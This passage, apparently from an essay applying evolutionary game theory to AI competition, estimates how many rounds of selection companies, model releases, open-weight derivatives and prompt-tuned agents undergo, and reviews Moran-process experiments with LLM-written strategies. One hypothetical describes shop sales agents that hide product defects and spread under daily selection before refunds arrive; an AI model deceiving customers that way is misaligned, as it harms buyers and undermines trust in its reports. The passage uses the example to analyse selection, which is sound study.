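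Ellison inferred that evolutionary forces may decide the outcome when players interact with small sets of neighbours. Montanari and Saberi (2018), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, showed that the number of neighbours is not the key property. They used the same kind of cost-dependent mistakes as in the β example and derived a formula for any network. When mistakes are rare, the typical time to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium is roughly

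τ ≈ e^(2βΓ)

where Γ is the height of a barrier. To find it for a simple network, imagine players switching to the new strategy one at a time. At each stage, count the links between those who have switched and those who have not, and subtract an amount h for every player who has switched, where h measures the built-in advantage of the new strategy. Γ is the highest value that this count reaches if the players switch in the most favourable order. In irregular networks, the same calculation must also cover parts of the network, because the slowest part determines the total time.

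In Miękisz's stag hunt, h is 0.2 per neighbour, so it is 0.4 on the ring, where each player has two neighbours. A growing block always has two links at its edges, so the count peaks at 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 whatever the size of the ring. When all 50 players interact with each other, h is 9.8 and the count peaks after 20 have switched, at 20 × 30 − 20 × 9.8 = 404. Part of that difference arises because payoffs add up over neighbours, so players with more neighbours lose more payoff when they make a mistake. Dividing by the number of neighbours gives barriers of 0.8 and about 8, and the larger one still grows in proportion to the population.

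Montanari and Saberi found that the barrier stays bounded in networks whose links connect only nearby points on a line, a grid or a similar low-dimensional space. In random networks where everyone has the same small number of links, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of players unless the new strategy has a large advantage, so the wait grows exponentially. This happens because any group that switches has many links to players who have not, even though each player has few neighbours. Selection is slow for the same reason in networks that combine local links with enough long-distance ones. AI agents that trade with others anywhere on the internet would probably form a network more like these than like the ring.

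Arieli and Young, in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, warn that most results on networks concern coordination games with two players and two strategies, and that nobody knows whether they extend to more general games. Convergence time also depends on which equilibrium the population is approaching. According to the literature review in *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), convergence to the efficient equilibrium (stag in this example) is faster on clustered networks, where a player's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other. The review also reports that division into separate communities makes coordination harder.

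### Populations that keep cycling

In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the three fitnesses always add up to zero, and the average payoff is always zero. The product of the three strategies' shares therefore never changes under the replicator equation. A population that starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors has a product of 0.031. The equilibrium of one-third each has a product of 0.037, so the population can never reach it.

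*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the replicator equation normally behaves in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Selection eliminates strategies that always do worse than some alternative. The mix of surviving strategies then circulates, repeatedly returning close to earlier states. If change comes in separate steps, each step takes the population slightly further from the equilibrium, because it follows a straight line where the true path curves.

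Over many cycles, each type's average share of the population converges to the equilibrium value of one third. When the shares are near one third, a full cycle takes about 10.9/w rounds, or 109 rounds when w = 0.1. Over 20 or 30 rounds, the starting shares would therefore be a much better guide than the equilibrium to which type is common. Some contests between AI systems, such as those between attackers and defenders in computer security, may be close to zero-sum. If so, the equilibrium would describe their long-run average but might never describe the systems in use at one time.

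Better learning rules do not fully solve the problem. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues cite a proof that no uncoupled learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Under an uncoupled rule, players adjust without knowing each other's payoffs.

### Long transients

A transient is the behaviour of a system before it reaches its long-run state. Ecologists such as Alan Hastings have argued that many natural populations may be in long transients, and that theorists have concentrated too much on steady states. They distinguish several causes of long transients, each of which can occur in evolutionary games.

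A saddle is an equilibrium that attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that is almost all rock is near a saddle. Scissors die out, while paper grows from very low numbers. If paper starts at one in a million and has a growth advantage over rock of 0.1 per round, it needs 138 rounds to reach half the population. Its share stays below 1% for the first 90 of those rounds, so rock would look like the winner for most of that time.

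When a small change in conditions makes a stable state disappear, it can leave behind a "ghost", a region where the population changes slowly. In the stag hunt with cost-dependent mistakes, a stable state with about 82% stag hunters disappears as the mistake rate rises past 6%. At a rate of 7%, the share of stag hunters drops from 100% to 87% in three rounds, but then takes eight more to reach 75%. The slowdown lasts longer the closer the mistake rate is to the threshold.

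One part of a system may settle quickly while another keeps changing. Suppose that two varieties of hawk fight in the same way but have different motives, which give one variety an advantage of 0.001 per round. With w = 0.1, the total share of hawks would come close to one half within a few dozen rounds, but the variety with the advantage would need 9,190 rounds to go from 1% to 99% of the hawks. Behaviour could therefore reach equilibrium long before the values behind it did.

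*Chance in finite populations.* If players only copy one another, one type eventually takes over any finite population, which is called fixation. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* gives an example of 100 players in the snowdrift game, which resembles hawk–dove. With 100 games between selection events, the population stayed near the mixed equilibrium, with about 19% cooperating, for a long time before one type took over. In this case, the equilibrium of the infinite-population model is the better prediction until fixation occurs.

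### Transients mistaken for final outcomes

Researchers often have to use simulations to study games on grids, so they must decide when a population has settled. Many have run a simulation for about 10,000 generations and averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, found that some of the stable levels reported this way may be temporary. They simulated the snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with players who imitated their neighbours. Runs generally ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. This happened quickly at some payoffs but took much longer at certain critical values, where cooperators and defectors in larger populations could coexist for an extremely large number of rounds.

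For most practical questions, coexistence that lasts that long can be treated as permanent. Mistaking a transient for an equilibrium matters more when the transient ends soon after the observer stops looking. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (Cliff, 2024) reports such a case. In an extended version of rock-paper-scissors, five species live on a grid and each beats two others. Zhong and colleagues (2022) removed some of these winning relationships and counted the surviving species after 100,000 steps, where each step gives every cell of the grid one chance to change on average. They described the results as the system's asymptotic behaviour, meaning its behaviour as time goes to infinity.

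Cliff reproduced their findings closely and then let the simulations continue. With two relationships removed and very little movement on the grid, all the runs had dropped to four species by about step 1,000. None lost another until about step 3,000, so four species looked stable for some 2,000 steps. About 20% of the runs still had four species after 170,000 steps, and the last of these dropped to three at around step 700,000. At a million steps, every run had three species. Some other versions of the game needed 10 million steps or more to settle.

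Cliff also ran the original game, and it eventually reached essentially the same outcomes as the versions with one, two or three relationships removed, so removing them had changed only the speed of convergence. The removals had a large effect on how many species were still alive at 100,000 steps, but a researcher who looked only at the final state would miss it.

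## How many rounds of selection AI competition contains

To turn the 92 rounds in the earlier example into a date, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a round of AI competition and how strong selection is in each one. Advantages add up across rounds, so 17 rounds with an advantage of 0.54 have about the same effect as 92 rounds with an advantage of 0.1. The number of years matters only because it limits the number of rounds.

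*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal rates of spread) to AIs in general. But selection could act on at least four different things in AI, and they meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Level | What continues | What drops out | How far values can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The firm, its staff and its methods | Firms that close or stop building leading models | Widely, because each firm decides how its models should behave |
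| Flagship releases | Data and training methods that the developer uses again | Models that the developer retires and no longer builds on | Between developers, and whenever one of them changes its training |
| Derivative open models | The published model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Models that nobody builds on | As far as further training can change the original |
| Prompts and agents | Instructions that gave good results | Instructions that the operator stops using | Within the range that the underlying model allows |

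### Companies

Selection among companies could have the largest effect on values, but it has had the fewest rounds. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Eighteen models led the index between March 2023 and June 2026, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi still reported new models from all three in *AI #195*, so competition has not yet removed any company that has held the lead.

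A company can also gain market share without driving anyone out. If one firm triples its business every year while another doubles, the advantage s is ln(3/2), or about 0.41 per year, and the faster firm needs about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of their combined business. This counts as selection on values only if the faster growth comes from how the firm's models behave, but it could just as easily come from lower prices or better chips.

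### Flagship releases

New models take the lead much more often than companies leave the market. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, and 17 other models then took the lead from February 2024 through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. If each change of lead were a round with s = 0.1, a type with a 1% share in February 2024 would have grown to only about 5% by the end of June 2026.

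The main developers release models at a similar pace. In Epoch's data, OpenAI released a numbered version every eight weeks on average between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with gaps of four to fourteen weeks. Anthropic released an Opus model about every ten weeks over the same period. Google was less regular. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro, but Zvi reports in *AI #192* that in October 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. He complained that nobody outside the company could use Carbon yet.

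Combining several developers makes the figures look more dramatic. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. However, a release by Meta is a round of selection for OpenAI's models only if OpenAI keeps or changes something because of it.

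More frequent releases can also mean weaker selection per release. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the steps between leading models have become smaller and more frequent. If a developer splits one update with an advantage of 0.1 into two with an advantage of 0.05 each, the number of rounds doubles but the total effect stays the same.

A steady series of releases may involve no selection between values. When OpenAI follows GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, it extends a lineage, a line of systems each built from or modelled on the one before. Selection would require OpenAI to have versions with different values and keep one because it did better.

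### Why a change of lead is not a replacement

In the later edition of Epoch's data, the lead passed from one company to another nine times up to June 2026. In eight other cases, one OpenAI model overtook another. That makes 17 new leaders, the same number The Decoder gave when it described the lead as having "changed hands 17 times". Globaia, which charts Epoch's scores, more recently counted 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, so there have probably been about three more since June.

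Some changes of lead are too small to mean much. When Epoch AI published its count, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. After Epoch recalculated the index, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Each score is uncertain by several points, so either model could have been better.

More importantly, the old leader usually stays in use. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models. In August 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that 84% of the text OpenRouter processed went to models that were not state of the art. Six models carried most of the traffic, with about 77% of the best performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually sensitive to price, but they show that a new leader can emerge without most of a market switching to it. Personal preference has a similar effect. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Zvi called GPT-6.2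 Astra the latest frontier model but said he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

Older models can operate inside newer products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. When its safety filters catch a request about cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers those about biology, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*. *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a page in the software directory TrustList, reports that Anthropic will not retire the model before November 2027. At the median pace, the lead would change about seven times before then.

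The number of product names also overstates the number of variants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. A customer who switches between them gets the same model with different safeguards.

User retention is a better measure of selection than index rankings. In July 2026, Tunguz (2026) put retention between the high single digits and about 40%, with the most loyal groups near 40% in their fifth month. Suppose two models attract equal numbers of users, and after five months one has kept 40% of them and the other 8%. The first now has five times as many of these users as the second, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.32 per month. At that rate, a model would take about two and a half years to go from 1% to 99% of users. Customers can thus select strongly between finished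 products, but if they choose by price and ability, the winner's values spread only because they happen to come with the product.

### Derivative open models

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can modify them. The best of these open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Most of the modified versions are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on all 1.86 million models there and drew family trees linking each modified model to the one it came from.

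Most of the models are alternatives to each other rather than successors, so their large number does not mean many rounds of selection. One family in the study, which begins with IBM's Granite 3.1, has 146 descendants but spans only five generations. Only two of the 18 direct offspring of IBM's model have offspring of their own so far, though the other 16 remain available on the site. The longest chains on Hugging Face reach nearly 40 generations, fewer than half of the 92 rounds in the example.

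Laufer and colleagues compared models on Hugging Face by their metadata, the short structured descriptions that accompany them. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, and two models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each of two offspring changes two at random. Each offspring still matches the parent on eight traits, but the two match each other on about six. If both offspring instead change the same two traits in the same way, they match the parent on eight and each other on all ten. The data look more like this second case.

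Several traits changed in a consistent direction from parent to offspring:

- Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence.
- Models that supported many languages gave rise to models that listed only a few, usually including English.
- Documentation shrank by about half, and around 30% of modified models had text that described itself as automatically generated.
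- The listed task changed in 23% of cases, often from basic work such as filling in missing words towards text generation or classification.

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drift", which in population genetics means change by chance. They suggest that market demand and developers' habits explain the trends. However, a trait can become common because many people make the same change when they copy a model, even if models with that trait are no more likely to have offspring. The study measures changes between parents and offspring but does not test whether the new traits give a model more descendants.

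The speed of these changes also limits what selection could build up. Suppose a disposition gives a model an advantage of 0.1 per generation but disappears in 15% of copies, the same rate at which licences changed. Each generation, the advantage multiplies the number of models with the disposition, relative to other models, by 1.105, and imperfect copying multiplies it by 0.85. The combined factor is 0.94, so the disposition becomes rarer despite its advantage, unless other models acquire it independently. Nobody knows whether values change as often as licences do. The metadata cover what developers report, so a model's honesty or willingness to help could change without any change in its description.

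### Prompts and agents

Selection can be fastest among the instructions given to a model and the agents that run on it. Suppose a shop has 100 sales agents with different instructions. Every night it deletes the instructions of the agents that sold least and copies the instructions of those that sold most. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, and 92 rounds take about three months.

However, the agents differ less than one might expect from their number. Webtekno reports that about a thousand agents running on Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. They could have different instructions and tasks, but they all had the dispositions that Anthropic trained into one model. Selection among the shop's agents could favour instructions to bargain harder, but not a disposition that no available instruction brings out.

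The underlying model may also change before selection has finished. If a new model arrives every eight weeks, the shop runs 56 nightly rounds on each one. If s is 0.1, instructions that start at 1% reach about 73% by then. The next model may respond to them differently, so their advantage could vanish or reverse.

Fast selection can also favour the wrong agents, because some results take longer than a day to appear. Suppose agents who hide a product's defects sell more, but customers ask for refunds a month later. If the shop selects on each day's sales and hiding defects has a daily advantage of 0.1, these agents grow from 1% to about 17% of the population before the first refunds arrive. An equilibrium calculation that included the refunds could predict the long run correctly and still miss this rise.

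### The argument from fast generations

Hendrycks expects AIs to evolve much faster than humans because they can go through new versions much more quickly. He points out that microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons, and suggests that an AI might adapt in hours as much as biological evolution does in hundreds of thousands of years. If he is right, a few years of competition could contain more than enough rounds of selection for equilibrium reasoning to work.

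If a human generation lasts 25 years, 200,000 years contain 8,000 generations. Fitting that many rounds of selection into eight hours would require one every 3.6 seconds. A program that tests short prompts on automatically marked problems might manage this. At one round every seven weeks, 8,000 rounds would take more than a thousand years. Faster processors shorten a round only when computing is the slow part, and they do little to speed up how customers decide whether to renew a contract or how investors decide whether to fund a company.

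The time that 92 rounds take therefore depends heavily on what counts as one:

| One round | Average or median length | Time for 92 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New Claude Opus model | 10 weeks | 18 years |
| New version in the GPT-5 series | 8 weeks | 14 years |
| Change of lead on Epoch's index | 7 weeks | 12 years |
| Flagship release by any of seven developers | 8 days | 2 years |
| Nightly selection of prompts | 1 day | 3 months |

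The argument from fast generations is strongest for prompts and agents, if results arrive quickly and the underlying model stays the same. It is weakest for companies, which choose their models' values but rarely drop out of the competition. AI could shorten the gap between flagship releases by doing more of the development work. Selection would then speed up if each release still tested a real difference in values.

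Fast rounds also help much less in games where selection depends on a rare coincidence. Even at one round per second, the 50 stag hunters in the earlier example would take about four million years on average to switch to hare if each responded to the whole population.

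## Chance and relative advantage among a few developers

The formulas for the speed of selection are accurate only for large populations. Three companies have produced every leader of Epoch AI's index, and Segreto's broader count of flagship releases covers seven developers. In populations this small, a worse type can take over by luck, and a member can get ahead by harming its rivals even if it also harms itself.

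### The Moran process

The standard model of a small population is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. The population always has N members. At each step, one member, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy that replaces a random member. Among AI developers, a step could represent one company dropping its approach and adopting another's. If there are two types and no new variants appear, the process ends with every member being the same type. The two possible uniform populations are called absorbing states because the process cannot leave them.

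Suppose that a new type has relative fitness r, meaning that each of its members is r times as likely as any other member to produce the next copy. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the probability that a single member of the new type eventually takes over, which is its fixation probability:

ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N)

The formula holds because, whenever the new type's numbers change, they are r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so each additional member raises the chance of takeover by 1/r times as much as the one before. With five members and r = 1.1, the first adds ρ, and the others add 0.91ρ, 0.83ρ, 0.75ρ and 0.68ρ. The total, 4.17ρ, must equal 1 because a type with all five members has already taken over, so ρ is 0.24.

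A type with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N. The table compares it with types that are 10% fitter or less fit:

| Relative fitness | 5 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.0003% |

In a population of 100, a 10% advantage makes a type nine times as likely to take over as it would be with no advantage, and a 10% disadvantage makes takeover almost impossible. In a population of five, a type with that advantage is only one and a half times as likely to take over as a type with that disadvantage.

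Repeated attempts don't remove the effect of chance. Suppose companies occasionally try the type that nobody is using, and do so equally often whichever type is common. In the long run, the population spends r^(N−1) times as long with the better type as with the worse one. With r = 1.1, the better type prevails more than 99.99% of the time among 100 companies but only 59% of the time among five. A forecaster who correctly identified the better type and predicted that it would prevail among the five would therefore be wrong 41% of the time.

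A type that starts with one member in a group of five and takes over the group needs about 20 steps on average, including steps in which a member copies its own type. At one step a year, a decade would usually be too short for a takeover. Switching costs can also make early accidents last, but in the Moran process chance alone can make them permanent.

### Stability in a finite population

In a game, fitness also depends on what the other members do. Write the payoffs for a newcomer type A and a resident type B as follows:

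| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | b |
| B | c | d |

In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, proposed that B is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N if two conditions hold:

1. A single A player has lower fitness than the B players: b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2).
2. A single A player takes over with a probability below 1/N.

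The first condition takes into account that nobody plays against itself. The A player meets N − 1 B players, while each B player meets one A and N − 2 others of its own type. When selection is weak, so that payoffs have only a small effect on fitness, the second condition becomes

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

In a large population, this simplifies to a + 2b < c + 2d. Dividing both sides by three gives the average payoffs of A and B when one third of the population plays A. If both strategies are ESSs in the usual sense, selection therefore favours A replacing B when A's invasion barrier is below one third, a result known as the one-third law.

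In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round, if A is tit-for-tat and B is defection, then a, b, c and d are 25, 14, 19 and 15. The invasion barrier for tit-for-tat is one seventh, so defection is an ESS in an infinite population. But one seventh is less than one third, so by the one-third law, a single tit-for-tat player in a large finite population is more likely to take over than it would be by chance alone.

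Under weak selection, this holds for populations of six or more. With six players, a lone tit-for-tat player is at a disadvantage, averaging 14 while the defectors average 15.8. But if the number of tit-for-tat players rises to three by chance, they average 18.4 and the defectors 17.4, and selection favors them from then on. With five players, the early disadvantage outweighs the later advantage, and a lone tit-for-tat player's chance of takeover is slightly below one in five.

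Playing more rounds together can compensate for a smaller population. For a game with the same differences between payoffs, Nowak and colleagues calculated that selection favours tit-for-tat if each pair plays, on average, more than 3 rounds in a very large population, more than 6.75 in a population of four and more than 10.5 in a population of three. With only two players, no number of rounds is enough.

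At N = 2, both stability conditions reduce to b < c. The payoffs a and d drop out because each player's only opponent uses the other strategy. A strategy's payoff against itself is central to the ordinary ESS definition but does not affect which of two players takes over. The one-third law also fails here, since the invasion barrier depends on a and d.

Both strategies in the earlier stag hunt are ESSs in an infinite population. But the same formulas show that, under weak selection, a single hare hunter is more likely to take over a population of ten or fewer stag hunters than it would be by chance. Stag is stable again in populations of 12 or more. Nowak and colleagues also describe a game in which B does better than A against either opponent, but only A is stable in populations of up to 17. They conclude that the ordinary ESS conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for stability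 in small populations.

According to *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, the outcome depends on the population size multiplied by the intensity of selection. The one-third law applies when this product is small, and the ordinary ESS conditions apply when it is large. Molina and Earn (2021) add that stability in a finite population can depend on how fitness differences change the shares of types. A forecaster of AI competition would therefore need to know how developers choose whom to imitate, as well as what each strategy earns.

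### Payoff relative to rivals

A hunter who chases a hare instead of helping a partner hunt stag gets 3 instead of 5, and the partner gets nothing instead of 5. The partner's loss barely affects the average payoff of stag hunters in a large population, but in a small one it can pull that average below the hare hunter's payoff.

Suppose that an action costs the actor k and costs one rival h. The average rival loses h/(N − 1), so the actor gains on its rivals if

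h > k(N − 1)

To gain on its rivals on average by harming one of them, a company must do more than twice as much harm as it spends in a market of three companies, more than six times as much in a market of seven, and more than 99 times as much in a market of 100. For example, a company that spends 10 to cost one competitor 25 gains on the average rival in a market of three but falls behind in a market of seven.

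*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the ESS to finite populations, where the strategy with the highest payoff relative to others may not have the highest absolute payoff. Biologists call behaviour spiteful when it harms both the animal doing it and another animal. Taylor and colleagues proved that if type A gets a higher payoff than type B when the two meet, selection favours A in every sufficiently small population, whatever payoff each type gets against its own type.

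One of their examples isolates the effect of harm. Every player, whether A or B, gets 3 from meeting an A player and 1 from meeting a B player. A and B always do equally well in an infinite population. But in a finite population of any size, a single B player among A players is three times as likely to take over as a single A player among B players, because B players meet slightly more A players than A players do.

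In another example, A earns more than B against either opponent (3.1 rather than 3 against A, and 1.02 rather than 1 against B), but selection still favours B in populations of up to 21. The usual prediction, that A should both invade and take over, holds fully only in populations of at least 102.

### Imitation among firms

In 1997, the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo applied relative-payoff selection to firms that copy the output of the most profitable firm in their market. Suppose five identical firms share a market, and the profit on each unit equals 60 minus the total number of units produced. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 10 units and earns 10 per unit, for a total profit of 100.

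If one firm increases its output to 12, the profit per unit falls to 8. The firm earns 96, less than before, but the others earn only 80. If they copy it, the profit per unit falls to zero. A firm that then cut its output back to 10 would earn 20, but its rivals would earn 24, so it would still have a reason to copy them. Vega-Redondo proved that when firms imitate this way and occasionally experiment, the market spends nearly all its time at the output where price equals the cost of an extra unit.

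Overproduction here hurts every rival equally, so having more firms doesn't dilute the harm as it does when an action targets one competitor. It also benefits customers, who get more of the product at a lower price, so selection on relative payoff need not harm anyone outside the competition.

Competition can be more wasteful when companies fight over a fixed prize. Suppose that five companies compete for a prize worth 100 and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each spends 16 at the Nash equilibrium and 20 at the finite-population ESS, where their total spending equals the value of the prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports that when entry is costly, players also enter more often than at the Nash equilibrium, and their total spending can exceed the value of the prize. In *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013), a small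 set of countries can divide a resource peacefully or fight over it. Evolutionarily stable preferences lead them to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept at the Nash equilibrium.

### Whether AI developers fit the model

The small number of leading AI developers fits these models, but several of their other assumptions are doubtful. In Vega-Redondo's model, firms imitate instead of working out what would increase their own profit. If its four rivals each produced 12 units, a firm that calculated its best response would cut its output from 12 to 6 and earn a profit of 36 instead of zero. AI developers can do such calculations, and they may also see a rival's prices and benchmark scores more clearly than its profits. If they copied whichever company had the most users, selling below cost could spread even if every company that tried it lost money.

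Investors can also compare an AI company with companies in other industries. A developer that loses less money than its four rivals has the highest payoff in its market, but it may still fail to raise money. Selection by investors would then depend at least partly on absolute payoffs.

The Moran process also requires one member to disappear whenever another gains a copy, whereas AI companies can all grow at once. Suppose five companies of equal size would each double their revenue in a year, but one takes an action that reduces its own growth to 90% and everyone else's to 60%. Its market share rises from 20% to about 23%, although its revenue is lower than it would have been. The action helps the company if its later success depends on market share, perhaps because customers prefer the market leader, but hurts it if later success depends on how much it can spend on research.

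Relative-payoff selection is more plausible when developers compete for something scarce, such as a single large contract or a batch of chips, than when each can find new customers. Even then, it would act first on how companies behave. A developer could try to ruin its competitors while selling a model that is honest and helpful to its users.

### Moran experiments with language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, ran a Moran process on strategies written by large language models (LLMs). For each style of prompt, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs.

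Each population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. In every match of 1,000 rounds, an agent used a random program with its attitude. An agent's chance of producing the next copy was proportional to its total payoff, and a run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. Some runs included noise, which flipped each move with a probability of 10%.

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other newer models, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often aggression took over with the default prompt, which describes the game openly. Of the agents that did not start out aggressive, half were cooperative and half were neutral.

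| Aggressive agents at the start | Chance alone | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 of 12, with noise | 33% | 16% | 15% | 24% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 66% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 of 12, with noise | 67% | 59% | 41% | 60% |

If all attitudes were equally fit, the probability that aggression takes over would equal its starting share, 67%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 60%, so aggression was at a slight disadvantage. The gap is about three times the standard error for 500 runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

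The fixation formula fits these results well. For a type that starts with i members, the chance of takeover is (1 − 1/r^i)/(1 − 1/r^N). At the balanced start without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive agents averaged about 1.64 points per round and its cooperative agents 2.59, so r was about 0.63. The formula gives aggression a 2% chance of takeover, the same as the observed rate. With eight aggressive agents at the start, the averages were 1.32 and 2.19, and the formula gives 13%, compared with 12% in the experiment.

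Aggression thus carried a penalty of nearly 40%, large enough to outweigh chance even among 12 agents. With a penalty of 10%, aggression would have taken over in about 21% of runs from the balanced start. Noise seems to have reduced the penalty below 10%, since the observed rates of 24% and 60% match the formula's results for penalties of about 7% and 5%. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident and so has less reason to retaliate.

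For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the default prompt, aggressive agents earned more against aggressive agents than cooperative or neutral agents did, so aggression was an ESS in the ordinary sense. But it took over in only 14% of GPT-4o runs and 4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from the balanced start, because cooperative and neutral agents earned much more from each other. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggression was not an ESS, because aggressive agents earned 1.00 against each other while cooperative agents earned 1.89 against them.

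GPT-4o's strategies also show how harming a rival can be an advantage in a very small population. Two of its cooperative agents earned 3.00 each per round. When an aggressive agent met a cooperative one, it earned 2.09 and the cooperative agent earned 1.55. Aggression therefore reduced the aggressor's payoff by 0.91 and its opponent's by 1.45. The aggressive agent earns more than its opponent if they are the only two players, but a single aggressive agent among three or more players earns less than the cooperators, because they also earn from each other.

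When Zúñiga Bolívar prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies, the share of runs in which aggression took over from a balanced start without noise rose from 2% to 23%. Across the 12 combinations of four new models and three prompt styles, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs that had noise and began with an aggressive majority. The three combinations above 67% all used Google's Gemini models.

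Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the basic tendency to cooperate hardly changed between the two Claude models. This holds for the balanced start without noise, but results in the other conditions changed a lot and in different directions. Some of the change may come from the method, because the later study had each company's own model turn its strategies into programs. Each result also depends on a single set of 75 strategies. More runs reduce the effect of chance in the Moran process but cannot show what would happen if the model wrote a different set.

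*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, August 2026), a follow-up, used a single model to write the programs for four Chinese developers' systems. With the default prompt and a balanced start, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With an aggressive majority and noise, it took over in 55% to 80% of runs across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and half of the combinations exceeded 67%. When a different model rewrote about a tenth of the programs, the rates of aggressive takeover from the balanced start changed by at most four percentage points, but the most common outcome switched between cooperative and neutral in five of the 12 combinations.

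These experiments tested attitudes the researchers had asked for, so they don't show which values a model would have without such instructions. They also never put models from different companies in the same population. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, a 2026 study by Willis and others, in which strategies spread among hundreds of agents through cultural evolution, found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group.

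The agents could not improve their strategies during a run either. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) calculated fixation probabilities for every pair among 164 strategies not generated by LLMs, including some they had trained to succeed in a Moran process. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening series of moves by which copies of the same strategy recognise each other. A handshake lets a strategy cooperate with its copies and treat newcomers differently, so it could protect an established group of AI agents from both more cooperative and more aggressive newcomers.

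## Redesign and copying in place of inheritance

The models of selection described so far assume that a copy behaves like its original. But AI developers deliberately change their systems between releases and borrow ideas from each other. These changes can speed up, cancel or reverse selection, so a forecaster needs a way to compare their effect with that of selection.

### The Price equation

George Price, who later wrote the 1973 paper on evolutionary stability with Maynard Smith, published an equation in 1970 that makes this comparison. Biologists first used it for changes in gene frequency. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, to keep account of traits that change during training although nobody is targeting them. The equation is

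Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the amount of some trait a member of the population has, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one round to the next. A member's relative fitness, w, is its number of descendants divided by the average number. Δz is the difference between the trait in a member's descendants and in the member itself. E is the average over the current population. The covariance Cov(w, z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z) and is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants.

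The equation follows from counting descendants. The next round's average is E(w(z + Δz)), and subtracting the current average E(z) leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since the average of w is 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z, which is the effect of selection. The last term, E(wΔz), is the effect of transmission, which includes every change in z between a member and its descendants.

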